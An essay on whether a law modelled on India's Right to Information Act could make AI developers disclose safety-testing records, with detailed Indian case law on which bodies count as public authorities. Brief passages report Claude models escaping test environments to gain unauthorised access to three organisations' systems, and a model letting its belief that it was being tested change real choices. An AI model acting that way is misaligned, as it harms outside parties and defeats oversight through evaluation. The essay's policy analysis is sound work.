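# Public-records laws as a model for disclosing AI safety testing: lessons from India's Right to Information Act

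## How a public-records law works and what AI safety records are

A public-records law, also known as a freedom-of-information or right-to-information law, lets people demand documents from the bodies it covers. It usually covers government departments and organisations close to government, but not most private companies. The Parliament of India passed *The Right to Information Act, 2005* (the RTI Act) in June of that year to replace the Freedom of Information Act of 2002. In the preamble, Parliament listed its aims as an informed citizenry, less corruption and governments that answer to the governed. It also acknowledged that disclosure can conflict with efficient administration, limited budgets and the confidentiality of sensitive information.

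Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. This testing produces safety records that many outsiders would like to read. The records consist of evaluation results, reports by red teams (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave), risk assessments, tests of safeguards and incident reports. Developers publish some of these records and keep the rest private. Whether a law modelled on India's Right to Information Act could require them to release the rest depends on how such a law works.

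### One request, from application to tribunal

Suppose an Indian ministry commissioned tests of a software system before buying it, and a citizen wants to read the test reports. Section 3 of the RTI Act gives "all citizens" the right to information, subject to the rest of the Act. The citizen applies on paper or electronically to the ministry's Central Public Information Officer, who handles requests, and pays a fee. Section 6 forbids the officer to ask why the citizen wants the reports. According to a digest of rulings published by the government training institute ISTM, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2018 that applicants need not give a motive, and held that the fee should normally be at most 50 rupees for the application and 5 rupees a page. If another public authority holds the reports, the ministry must pass the application on within five days and tell the citizen.

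The officer has thirty days to hand over the reports or refuse on a ground in the Act, and only forty-eight hours if the information concerns someone's life or liberty. Missing the deadline counts as a refusal, so the requester can appeal even if the officer never answers, and any information provided late is free. An officer who refuses must give reasons and name the authority that hears appeals. If only part of a report is exempt, the officer may release the rest and explain why the exempt part was withheld.

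If the company that supplied the software gave the ministry its own documents in confidence, the officer must notify the company within five days of the request, before releasing them. The company has ten days to object, and the deadline for a decision moves from thirty days to forty. The company can appeal against release but cannot veto it, though the Act gives legally protected trade secrets stronger protection than other confidential material.

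A citizen whose request is refused or ignored has thirty days to appeal to a more senior officer in the same ministry. That officer must decide within thirty days, or within forty-five if they give written reasons. The citizen then has ninety days to file a second appeal with the Central Information Commission (CIC), which is outside the ministry. Appeals involving state bodies go to equivalent state commissions. The President appoints the CIC's chief commissioner and up to ten other commissioners on the advice of a committee made up of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and a cabinet minister.

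Two rules give the CIC much of its power. In any appeal, the official who refused the request must prove that the refusal was justified. When the CIC inquires into a complaint, it may examine any record under the authority's control that the Act covers, and the authority may not withhold that record on any ground, so the commissioners can read a disputed test report before ruling on it. Their decision binds the ministry. They can order release, require the ministry to publish whole categories of information or change how it keeps records, award compensation, and fine the official. Under the Act's deadlines, a citizen who files each appeal at once reaches the CIC within about 75 days of the original request, but the Act sets no deadline for the CIC's decision.

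### Which bodies owe the duty

None of these steps is available unless the body holding the record is a "public authority". Section 2(h) defines the term in two parts.

The first part depends on how a body was created. It covers any authority, body or self-governing institution that was "established or constituted" in one of four ways: under the Constitution, through an Act of Parliament, through a state law, or through a government notification or order. This includes ministries, courts and statutory regulators, however they are funded.

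The second part depends on a body's present relationship with government. It adds any "body owned, controlled or substantially financed" by the government, and any non-government organisation "substantially financed, directly or indirectly" with government funds. Parliament did not define "controlled" or "substantially", so the courts have had to decide how much control or funding is enough.

Neither part of the definition mentions a body's size, the public's dependence on it or the harm it could do. In 2012, two members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, asked whether private electricity distribution companies were outside the Act, and if so why. The reply by the minister, V. Narayanasamy, in the Lok Sabha's *Jurisdiction of RTI Act* (2012), does not say whether they were. He repeated the two-part definition and then pointed to section 2(f), which defines "information" to include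 information about any private body that a public authority can obtain under another law. So a citizen who cannot send a request to a power company may still be able to get some of its records by asking a public authority with the legal power to demand them.

Section 2(f) also covers e-mails, opinions, logbooks, contracts, samples and "data material held in any electronic form". If a law on AI developers copied that wording, its plain meaning would cover trained models, because a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are electronic data. Developers could then withhold the weights only under an exemption.

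### Publishing without a request

Section 4 of the RTI Act imposes a second duty, usually called proactive disclosure. Each public authority had 120 days from the Act's passage to publish information under seventeen headings, and must update it every year. The headings include the authority's functions, its decision-making procedure, the rules and manuals its staff use, its budget, its employees' pay, and the names of those who have received permits or concessions from it. Authorities must also publish the relevant facts when they form important policies. Parliament wanted them to publish enough unprompted that people would have "minimum resort to the use of this Act".

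One of the seventeen headings requires every authority to publish a statement of the categories of documents it holds. The authority must separately keep its records catalogued and indexed. Without these, a citizen would have to guess what records exist before asking for them, as outsiders now do with AI developers.

### What an AI developer publishes and what it keeps

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, issues two main kinds of safety document. One is the system card, which comes out with a new model and reports the tests on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for instance, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. The card for their successors, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has sections on biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of models acting as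 agents, and attempts to hijack a model with hidden instructions.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than models in earlier reports. The report must include the threats considered, the evaluations and their results, the safeguards in place, and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risks.

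Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 shows how much detail such records can contain. One chapter argues, in numbered claims, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers would reject. An appendix describes how the company monitors its staff's use of the models and what that monitoring might miss. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights "Model 2", an unreleased system somewhat more capable than the best public Claude of the time. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The report also discloses a lapse that The Next Web covered under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

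Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but came to approve of them because the company revealed alarming things "that it did not have to disclose". He approved only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers cannot check that assumption from the published document alone. They would need the underlying records, which are mostly internal.

The most obvious unpublished record is the unredacted version of the public report. Anthropic's policy promises the full text to at least 200 employees, and the company says where it has cut the public version, though the reasons it gives may be very general. Anthropic's earlier *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that its internal version also includes proprietary information, unfinished analyses, and details "that could enable threat actors". The risk of helping threat actors is greatest with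 full red-team reports, because an account of how testers got past a safeguard can also serve as instructions for doing it again.

The importance of the cuts became clearer in November 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had seen confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered in August posed a low risk of catastrophe, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning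 threshold. METR reached that view using a private version of the report and extensive other data that ordinary readers did not have.

Raw evaluation logs are a separate category of record. A system card typically reduces thousands of transcripts to a percentage. The Mythos 5.2 card reports that in 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and let that belief affect a real choice. A forum writer, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found the figure hard to interpret because of confusing wording and incomplete results, and noted that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Someone with the transcripts could try to work that out. Surveys raise the same difficulty. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report,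 criticised a survey of model use for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A reader would need the questionnaire and the answers to judge those criticisms independently.

The last category is incident files, and there is a documented attempt to obtain them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reported that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. US Representative Greg Casar demanded more information, and Anthropic replied on 24 August. A follow-up letter from Casar's office lists what the reply had not fully answered: which models and what period the company's review of 141,006 test runs covered, whether these three incidents were the only ones, what tasks the models had been set, what their reasoning traces show,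 and how close one model came to obtaining funds. A developer would probably have at least the reasoning traces and task prompts on file.

Outsiders sometimes see internal records, but only with the developer's consent. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms in future. Google, Meta and OpenAI also allowed this kind of access when they joined Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

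The clearest difference from the RTI Act is who decides what stays secret. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic explained that it cuts commercially sensitive text where no "commensurate public benefit" would justify printing it. That test is sensible, and a public-records tribunal might apply a similar one, but Anthropic applies it to its own documents. Reviewers may comment on the result, and The Next Web reported that Anthropic had a Claude model check the draft of the August report for over-redaction, which took 24 minutes. Unlike the CIC, none of these reviewers can order a passage restored.

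### A right to request and a duty to publish

A legislature that wanted more of this material made public could create a right to request any record a covered developer holds, or require developers to publish documents that the statute lists. Each approach would make some records public that the other would not.

With a right to request records, Casar's staff could have asked for the prompts and reasoning traces from the three incidents, and Anthropic would have had to produce them or cite an exemption and defend it, even if no legislator had foreseen those particular documents. Under a duty to publish, Anthropic would have to release the prompts only if the statute required incident reports and specified that they include prompts.

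Model 2, by contrast, supports a duty to publish, because outsiders did not know the model existed and so could not have requested its test results. A rule requiring publication for powerful internal models would reveal such a system without anyone having to ask. A publishing duty can also make a company write something new, such as an overall risk assessment, whereas the RTI Act gives access only to information that an authority already holds or controls. Publication also gives every reader the same document at the same time, and if the statute fixes the contents, readers can compare companies.

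Applicants under India's Right to Information Act do not have to give a reason for their request, so an officer cannot favour a safety researcher over someone working for a competitor. A drawback of applying this rule to AI developers is that only the law's exemptions would protect trade secrets and dangerous details.

Anthropic's policy already resembles a duty to publish, because it lists required contents and sets a timetable. But the company can rewrite the policy, and it issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If a statute set the list, the company could not change it. The statute could also combine a duty to publish with a right to request documents, as India's does, so that people could use a published list of document categories to see what they can ask for.

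Whichever design a drafter prefers, they must still make four decisions. The first is which bodies the law covers, and whether it uses a general definition like section 2(h) or describes AI developers directly. The second is whether people apply to the developer or to a regulator that can demand the developer's records. The third is which records the law opens, from published summaries to raw logs, and what a developer may withhold. The fourth is how the law is enforced, including who hears an appeal, whether that tribunal may read the disputed record, how quickly it must rule, and what penalty a developer faces for refusing.

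## Measuring public funding and government control

Most of the case law on "controlled" and "substantially financed" in section 2(h) comes from two Supreme Court judgments, one about co-operative societies and one about colleges. The judgments left much unresolved, as a long dispute over India's cricket board shows.

### Kerala's co-operatives

In *Thalappalam Ser. Coop. Bank Ltd. v. State of Kerala* (2013), the Supreme Court of India had to decide whether co-operative societies in Kerala, including co-operative banks, were public authorities under the RTI Act. The state's Registrar of Co-operative Societies, who supervises them, had issued a circular in June 2006 declaring that they all were, on the ground that a state law had formed them. In May 2007, a man named Sunil Kumar asked the Mulloor Rural Co-operative Society for details of certain members' bank accounts. The society refused,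 saying the information was confidential and unconnected with any public activity. The State Information Commission ruled that the society had broken the Act.

Judges of the Kerala High Court then disagreed for several years. One bench thought the Act's coverage of each society depended on how much government money it received. A larger bench held that the Act covered all of them, because a liberal reading would promote transparency. On 7 October 2013 the Supreme Court overturned that decision and quashed the circular as it applied to these societies.

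The judges first rejected the circular's reasoning. They distinguished a body that a statute creates from one that a statute merely governs, and put co-operative societies in the second group because members form a society before registering it under the state's Act. Nobody argued that the government owned the societies, so the remaining questions were whether it controlled or financed them.

The Supreme Court classed the Kerala registrar's powers over co-operative societies as supervision rather than control, although the state's lawyer had a respectable argument. The registrar could audit and inspect a society, hold inquiries, and even remove its management and appoint an administrator. But "controlled" appears between "owned" and "substantially financed" in section 2(h), so the judges concluded that it must describe something of similar weight, namely substantial control over a body's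 management and affairs. In Kerala, a general meeting of members had the final say and an elected or appointed committee ran each society. The Court also noted a constitutional amendment, in force since 2012, that bars governments from suspending a co-operative's board if they hold no shares in it and have given it no loan, aid or guarantee.

A decision-maker applying this control test should therefore ask who chooses the people in charge and who takes the decisions. Inspection powers alone, however many, are not enough. The Law Commission of India's *Legal Framework* (2018), a report on the cricket board by the body that advises the government on law reform, cites a Madras High Court case about a road company. The judges held that the government controlled the company because it controlled the composition of the board of directors.

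The Supreme Court held that substantial financing must be real and "not moderate, ordinary, tolerable". Receiving subsidies, grants, exemptions or privileges is not enough. Under this dependence test, the record must show that the body "practically runs by such funding" and would "struggle to exist" without it. The judges added that schemes open to the whole co-operative sector, such as deposit guarantees, do not count. They cited private schools that get 95% of their money from government grants as an example of bodies that might qualify.

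The same passage of the judgment contains a less demanding standard. Quoting dictionaries, the judges observed that "substantial" is closer to "material" or "of considerable value" and does not mean "dominant" or "majority". A grant worth a fifth of an organisation's budget could be of considerable value even if the organisation could survive without it. The Court did not have to choose between the two standards, because nobody had shown that the societies depended on government money at all.

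It placed the burden of proof on the applicant or the government, though a body may bring its own evidence to show that it is private. It also let commissions examine a particular society on its facts. The Punjab and Haryana High Court's *Paramjit Singh v. The State Information Commission and others* describes how this worked for one hospital. Judges sent the dispute back with instructions to decide each case separately, and in July 2016 five state commissioners found that the government neither substantially controlled nor substantially financed the hospital.

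### Aided colleges and the size of the share

Six years after the Kerala case, colleges and schools that received public grants argued that the Act did not cover non-governmental organisations (NGOs). In *D.A.V. College Trust and Management Society v. Director of Public Instructions* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because it would have made the Act's clause on NGOs pointless. The judges reasoned that a government does not own or control an NGO, so whether the Act covers one depends only on its government funding.

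The Supreme Court then held that "substantially" means "a large portion", which need not exceed half. The Delhi High Court had also held in 2010, in a case about the National Stock Exchange, that majority funding is not required. The Supreme Court refused to fix a percentage and gave two examples to explain why. An NGO with total capital of Rs 10,000 that receives Rs 5,000 from the government is not substantially financed, although the share is 50%. An NGO that receives hundreds of crores of rupees (a crore is ten million) may be, even if the money is less than half its funds. So the absolute sum matters as well as the share. The first example is slightly odd, because an NGO that lost half its capital might well collapse, and it would qualify if dependence were the only test.

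The judges kept a form of that test but changed its wording and its role. They asked whether a body could "carry on its activities effectively" without government finance, so more bodies would count as dependent than if the question were about bare survival. They also treated dependence as sufficient proof of substantial financing, whereas the Kerala judgment reads as if it were necessary. Two judges sat in each case, so the later bench could not overrule the earlier one, and it quoted the "struggle to exist" passage with approval. Lawyers on either side can therefore cite a Supreme Court judgment that supports their case.

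The Court gave more weight to discounted land than it had in 2013. It held that giving a hospital or college a city site free or at a heavy discount could by itself be substantial financing if the institution could not have opened without it, even if annual support later dwindled. A decision-maker must value the land both at the date of allotment and at the date when someone disputes the body's status. Requesters have since made a related argument in the Delhi High Court about electricity distributors that received government assets at nominal rates.

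From 2004–05 to 2006–07, government grants covered more than 40% of expenditure at each of the three Chandigarh institutions run by the D.A.V. society. M.C.M. D.A.V. College received over Rs 1.5 crore a year (about 44%), D.A.V. College received between Rs 3.6 crore and Rs 4.5 crore, and the senior secondary school's share was above 44%. By 2015–16 the annual grants had risen to Rs 11.3 crore, Rs 17.6 crore and Rs 5.1 crore respectively. The government also paid 95% of staff salaries. The judges gave this considerable weight because teaching is a college's essential work and much of the remaining spending went on hostels and similar items. They held that all three institutions were public authorities. In the other appeals, they found that the High Court had not examined the funding properly and sent those cases back.

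Other courts and the CIC have accepted much smaller contributions. The Law Commission collected many of the rulings, and the table lists some of them alongside the two Supreme Court judgments.

| Body or example | Who ruled, and when | Government support | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example given in a case about the Krishak Bharati co-operative | Delhi High Court, 2010 | Rs 20 lakh (2 million) in a budget of Rs 10 crore, or 2% | Yes |
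| A school society, under tax law | Karnataka High Court, 2011 | 34.33% | Yes |
| Population Services International | Delhi High Court, September 2013 | Rs 11–16 crore; the judge thought over 10% of revenue would do | Yes |
| Private schools, as an example | Supreme Court, October 2013 | 95% | Possibly |
| Indian Banks' Association | CIC, 2017 | 43% from public-sector sources, tax concessions and rent-free premises | Yes |
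| Gymkhana Club, Ooty | CIC, 2017 | 67 acres in a tourist town for Rs 220 a year | Yes |
| D.A.V. colleges and school | Supreme Court, 2019 | 40–44% of expenditure and 95% of salaries | Yes |

The lowest figures all predate the Kerala judgment of October 2013, so a commissioner who relied on them today would have weak legal support. Judging by the D.A.V. institutions, the safest comparison after 2013, a body that gets 40% or more of a large budget from the state probably qualifies. Between about 10% and 40%, the outcome depends on the sums involved, what the money pays for, and which judgment the commissioner emphasises.

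### The cricket board

The Board of Control for Cricket in India (BCCI) is a hard case for both definitions because it is rich, powerful and formally private. Cricket associations founded it in 1928, and it is now a society registered in Tamil Nadu. It picks the national team and has a near-monopoly over organised cricket. It is funded by media rights, sponsorship and ticket sales.

In December 2017 Geeta Rani asked the sports ministry on what authority the BCCI represented India and selected players, and why governments supplied it with infrastructure. The ministry replied that it did not have the information, and refused to transfer the request because the BCCI had not declared itself a public authority. She appealed, and on 1 October 2018 the CIC held that the BCCI was a public authority. Commissioner M. Sridhar Acharyulu ordered it to appoint information officers and, as Rediff's *Big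 verdict* (2026) recounts, to publish the information that section 4 requires. The BCCI went to the Madras High Court, which set the order aside in September 2025 without deciding whether the board was a public authority, and told the CIC to reconsider the question. On 18 May 2026 another commissioner, P. R. Ramesh, dismissed Rani's appeal.

*BCCI Not a Public Authority Under RTI Act, Rules Central Information Commission* (Sourav, 2026) gives the fullest account of Ramesh's reasons. No statute or government order created the BCCI, and the government has no representatives on its working committee and no authority over its finances or management. Ramesh held that tax exemptions open to all charities are incidental benefits that fall far short of substantial financing. According to Vajiram & Ravi's *BCCI and RTI*, he interpreted the funding test as covering only money essential to a body's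 survival, so he did not count police deployment at matches either. The 2018 order had relied on the public character of the BCCI's work, but Ramesh pointed out that section 2(h) does not mention public functions.

Part of this reasoning relies on cases that concern a different legal question. To decide what control means, the commissioner used judgments on Article 12 of the Constitution, which determines whether a body counts as "the State" and must respect fundamental rights. The Supreme Court had expressly put those cases aside in 2013 when it interpreted "controlled" for the RTI Act. On finance, he relied on *Zee Telefilms* (2005), another Article 12 case, in which the judges found that the government gave practically no assistance to meet the BCCI's "whole or entire expenditure". Section 2(h) sets a much lower threshold for public funding. The result would probably have been the same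 under the correct authorities, because the 2013 judgment also excludes mere regulation from the meaning of control, and it would be hard to argue that a body with the BCCI's commercial income would struggle to exist without public help.

The Law Commission made the best case for the opposite result in a report that the Supreme Court prompted in 2016 by asking whether the BCCI should come under the Act. The Commission accepted that the central government gave the board no direct grants, but it counted three kinds of indirect help. Between 1997 and 2007, the BCCI received tax exemptions worth about Rs 21.68 billion (Rs 2,168 crore). State governments leased land cheaply to cricket associations, including about 50,000 square metres in Himachal Pradesh for 99 years at one rupee a month. Governments also let the board use public infrastructure that they could have rented out.

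The Commission argued mainly that the government finances a body when it chooses not to collect tax from it, because that tax would otherwise have become public money. The report cites a Punjab consumer tribunal that had reasoned similarly in 2012 that "funds" include money saved as well as money received. The CIC also used this argument against political parties.

Counting forgone revenue as public funding is economically sound. If a government collects Rs 10 crore from a charity and returns it as a grant, both end up with the same amount of money as if the government had never collected it. If the law counted only the grant, a ministry could keep a favoured body out of the Act by forgoing revenue from it instead of giving it a grant.

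The application to the BCCI is less convincing. The Law Commission quoted the "struggle to exist" passage but never showed that the board would struggle without public funding. It also did not compare the Rs 2,168 crore exemption with the BCCI's income over the same ten years, so readers cannot tell whether the exemption was large relative to that income. The cheap land in Himachal Pradesh went to a state association, which is a separate body. The Commission also counted the BCCI's monopoly as financing, reasoning that it let the board raise money that might otherwise have reached the treasury, but by that reasoning almost any dominant company would be publicly financed.

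Its evidence of government control was also weak. The government approved the board's proposals to hold international events, matches against Pakistan needed official consent, and politicians from ruling parties had often been the board's president. But the power to block particular matches is much less than control of the whole organisation, and a minister elected by cricket associations is not a government appointee.

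The Wire's *BCCI Runs on Public Money, Why Can't It Answer Citizens' RTI Queries* sets out several objections to the 2026 order from Venkatesh Nayak, who directs the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative and has sought the BCCI's records for years. Nayak endorses the Law Commission's view of indirect support and criticises the order for overlooking an August 2018 letter in which the sports ministry agreed that the BCCI "shall be declared as public authority". Counterview's *Night watchman of the govt* (2026) adds that the government told Parliament in 2016 that the board received substantial indirect funding through tax concessions and subsidised land.

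These documents matter as evidence, and a careful order would have dealt with them. But they do not settle the legal question, because a ministry's agreement cannot make a body substantially financed if it is not. Nayak also objects that one commissioner reversed another without referring the case to a larger bench. However, the High Court had already set aside the 2018 order and asked for a fresh decision, which weakens this objection.

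### Calculating the public share

Much of this argument took place without any arithmetic. A decision-maker who wants to compare one body with another can start from a simple fraction:

**Public share = (grants + value of below-market land or services + forgone tax) ÷ total resources**

All the figures should cover the same year. The value of a discount on land is the market rent minus what the body paid. Forgone tax is what the body would have owed without the exemption, minus what it paid. The denominator is the body's total resources, which are its cash income, including grants, plus the value of the land or services it received in kind. Forgone tax is not added to the denominator, because the money the body saved is already part of its income.

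Take an invented charity that runs a hospital on state land, for which it pays a token rent.

| Item | Rs crore a year |
|---|---|
| Government grants | 6 |
| Patient fees and donations | 84 |
| Market rent of the land | 10 |
| **Total resources** | **100** |
| Income tax saved | 12 |
| Customs duty saved on imported equipment | 8 |
| Property tax saved | 4 |

The hospital's public share is (6 + 10) ÷ 100, or 16%, if forgone tax is excluded, and (6 + 10 + 24) ÷ 100, or 40%, if it is included. At 16%, the share is far below that of the D.A.V. colleges, and a commissioner could reasonably call the hospital private, though a requester would answer that the Delhi High Court once found sums of Rs 11–16 crore significant. At 40%, the share is almost the same as the colleges'.

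A defensible middle position is to count tax relief only when the government grants it specially to a particular body. The 2026 order discounted exemptions that all charities enjoy, and the Supreme Court had said something similar about schemes for the whole co-operative sector. If the hospital's income-tax exemption is of this general kind, but the government waived customs duty and property tax by special order, the result is (6 + 10 + 12) ÷ 100, or 28%. This rule stops a ministry from disguising a grant as a tax waiver, without sweeping in every registered charity. The drawback is a new argument about which exemptions are general. Any new law that borrows the funding test, including one on AI developers, should state which tax relief counts.

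The choice of denominator can also change the calculated public share. In the D.A.V. case, the Supreme Court divided the grants by expenditure, which gives the same result as dividing by receipts if a body spends everything it receives. The hospital doesn't spend everything. It spends Rs 50 crore in cash and uses land worth Rs 10 crore, so dividing by expenditure raises its public share from 16% to about 27% (16 ÷ 60). This method tends to overstate the public share of any body that is building up a surplus. An annual calculation may understate the share for a body that received a valuable site decades ago, which is why the judges also wanted the land valued at allotment.

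The dependence test requires a separate calculation. With Rs 90 crore of cash income and Rs 50 crore of spending, the hospital has a surplus of Rs 40 crore, on which it saved 30% in income tax. Without any support, its income would fall to Rs 84 crore and its spending would rise to Rs 72 crore, because it would have to pay market rent, customs duty and property tax. It would still have a surplus of Rs 12 crore, or about Rs 8.4 crore after income tax at the same rate, so it would survive comfortably. The hospital is therefore a private body under the 2013 wording, even if forgone tax counts as funding, but a 40% share of a large budget might be enough by itself to make it a public authority under the 2019 wording.

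### Who has to find the figures

Calculating the public share of a body's funding requires figures that the requester usually has to provide. In a CIC decision on the National Cooperative Union of India, reproduced by Indian Kanoon, the union explained that it received government money project by project in varying amounts, while rent from its own buildings met its establishment costs. The CIC noted that the requester had no substantial proof that the union was a public authority. Geeta Rani did not appear at the 2026 hearing on the BCCI, and Sourav reports that the commissioner also held this against her.

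Tax figures are especially hard to get. Counterview reports that when Nayak asked for the BCCI's outstanding tax demands, the central tax board refused, saying it held the information in confidence. Even the tax board may not know the final amount. The BCCI told the CIC that it had gone two decades without exemptions, and the Law Commission confirms that the BCCI lost its registration as a charity from 2007–08. But The Wire reports that in February 2025 the Bombay High Court set aside a tribunal's adverse remarks on the BCCI's tax status, so the registration remains valid for now. If that ruling stands, the government might have to refund thousands of crores. The forgone tax could then be close to nothing or very large, depending on a separate lawsuit.

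A statute could ease the problem by requiring any organisation that receives public support above a set value to publish the amounts, including special tax relief. Requesters would then no longer lose because they lacked the figures, and the dispute would be about what the figures mean.

### Tying the duty to the grant

One way to avoid the calculation is to set a fixed grant threshold. In 2010 India's sports ministry declared that every national sports federation receiving a grant of Rs 10 lakh or more would be a public authority. The rule was easy to apply but did not cover bodies that received their support in other forms.

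The National Sports Governance Bill had treated every recognised national sports body as a public authority, according to the Law School Policy Review (2025), but the National Sports Governance Act 2025, which became law that August, covers only those that receive government grants or other financial assistance. These bodies are public authorities only "with respect to utilisation of such grants" or other assistance, as quoted in The Tribune's *National Sports Governance Bill becomes an Act after President Murmu's assent*. The BCCI cited this provision in its defence before the CIC, and Nayak regards the late change as a way to exclude the board.

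Under this rule, even a small grant creates the duty to disclose, so nobody has to prove that a grant is substantial. But the duty covers only what the grant paid for. By contrast, an aided college that qualifies under section 2(h) must answer requests about all its records, including those on activities it funds from fees. If Parliament applied the sports rule to the invented hospital, a patient could find out how it spent its Rs 6 crore grant, but could not demand the infection records of a ward funded entirely by fees.

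## Deciding whether running public infrastructure is enough

A company can provide a service that millions of people depend on while receiving little public money and choosing its own managers. The Delhi High Court considered two such cases in 2026. In March, a judge sent the dispute over Delhi's privatised electricity distributors back to the CIC without deciding whether they were public authorities. In July, two other judges held that the National Stock Exchange was a public authority. Neither ruling ended the dispute, which in both cases is nearly as old as the RTI Act.

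### Delhi's electricity distributors

Until July 2002 a state body, the Delhi Vidyut Board, distributed electricity across Delhi, except in the cantonment and the area that the New Delhi Municipal Council serves. The Delhi government then divided the board's distribution business into three zones and transferred each to a company. Justice Kaurav (2026), in *North Delhi Power Ltd. versus Govt. of NCT of Delhi*, records that the board's land, substations, employees and customers went with the business. Reliance Energy holds 51% of two of the companies, BSES Rajdhani and BSES Yamuna, and manages them. Tata Power holds 51% of the third and manages it. This company was North Delhi Power and is now called Tata Power Delhi Distribution, according to *Delhi High Court sets aside Central Information Commission's orders* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm JSA. The Delhi government kept the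 other 49% of each company, although the companies say that state-owned enterprises hold those shares.

The CIC ruled on 16 March 2006 that all three were public authorities. The High Court set the order aside in September because the CIC had not given them a hearing, and told the CIC to start again. The CIC reached the same conclusion on 30 November. The High Court stayed this second order on 23 January 2007 and took nineteen years to rule on it.

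Meanwhile, companies challenged similar orders in other High Courts, and the CIC asked the Supreme Court to move the cases to one court. The Supreme Court declined in February 2022. It said that whether a body is a public authority is a mixed question of law and fact, so a single answer could not apply to every company.

The stay left some requesters unable to get records from either the government or the distributors. In a 2024 CIC case published on Indian Kanoon, Delhi's power department said that it did not have the records a man wanted, that they belonged to Tata Power's distributor, and that the distributors had a stay from 2007.

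Before Kaurav, the distributors argued that private shareholders own most of each company and run it day to day, that the government pays none of their running costs, and that they make profits and pay tax. They also argued that the 49% stake held by a state-owned enterprise does not count, because section 2(h) refers to the "appropriate government" and the enterprise is not itself a government.

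Although the Delhi government had privatised the electricity network, its lawyer argued that the Right to Information Act covered the companies running it. She and counsel for an employees' union said that a law of a state legislature had established the companies, since they existed because of Delhi's electricity reform law and the government had formed them. The lawyers also argued that the companies had received assets worth thousands of crores at nominal rates, which amounted to substantial financing, and that their work should be open because they performed a public function.

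Kaurav did not decide any of this, reasoning that the CIC can take evidence with the powers of a civil court, whereas a High Court reviewing its orders does not reassess facts. He noted that courts had already sent back similar cases about the operators of Mumbai and Bangalore airports. On 20 March 2026 he set the CIC's orders aside, asked it to decide afresh within six months of receiving his judgment, and left every argument open. His judgment removed the 2006 finding but did not rule that the distributors are private bodies.

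Kaurav quoted precedents to guide the CIC, but they differ on inherited assets. In a 2018 case about Batra Hospital, the Delhi High Court held that cheap land leased under a general policy was not government finance, because the policy aimed to make health care affordable for the public. A year later, the Supreme Court held in the D.A.V. case that cheap land can be substantial financing. The CIC could partly reconcile these decisions by asking whether the help was general or special. Delhi's transfer was special, since it benefited three particular companies. The companies could answer that the government received shares in return, which makes the transfer look more like an investment than a gift. But an investment is also financing, and section 2(h) does not say that financing must be a gift.

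The case included a fourth company, the gas distributor Indraprastha Gas. Two state-controlled energy companies each hold 22.5% of it and the Delhi government holds 5%, so state or state-linked shareholders own half of it, a slightly larger share than in the electricity companies. But Indraprastha Gas inherited nothing from the Vidyut Board. A commissioner who thought ownership was decisive might apply the Act to the gas company first, while one who cared most about inherited assets might apply it only to the electricity companies.

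### The National Stock Exchange

The National Stock Exchange (NSE) began as a company in November 1992 and was never part of a government department, but it needed official recognition before it could open for trading. The central government holds the power to recognise exchanges and has delegated it to the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI).

On 7 June 2007 a full bench of the CIC declared stock exchanges to be public authorities. It regarded them as "quasi" governmental bodies (Rediff, *NSE comes under RTI ambit, says Delhi HC*, 2010). The CIC also told the NSE and the Jaipur Stock Exchange to set up a system for handling requests, according to Thyagarajan's *Supreme Court stays CIC order declaring NSE a public authority*. The NSE obtained a stay within a month.

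In *National Stock Exchange of India Limited versus Central Information Commission & Others*, Justice Khanna (2010) rejected the NSE's challenge on 15 April 2010. He accepted that registering a company does not make it a public authority. But he held that the government can later turn a private company into an "authority" within the first part of section 2(h), and that it had done so with the NSE.

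Khanna reached that result in two steps. First, he drew on dictionaries and constitutional cases to define an authority as a body that has a power of command or performs public functions. The NSE's founding documents gave it the task of regulating share dealing in the public interest. It could make and enforce rules for its members, settle disputes and impose penalties. He then held that the word "constituted" covers a later order that gives an existing body a special status. SEBI's recognition of the NSE was such an order, and it counted as a government order because SEBI was exercising the central government's power.

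Khanna also found that the government controlled the NSE. He relied on *K.C. Sharma*, a 2002 case in which an employee of the Delhi Stock Exchange challenged his dismissal and the Delhi High Court found that the government had "deep and pervasive" control over that exchange.

The NSE appealed to a two-judge bench, which suspended Khanna's ruling on 4 May 2010 (Jha, *RTI Act applies to National Stock Exchange*). The appeal was not decided until 1 July 2026, when Justice Shankar, writing for the bench, upheld Khanna's ruling on both recognition and control (*National Stock Exchange of India Ltd versus Central Information Commission & Ors*, 2026).

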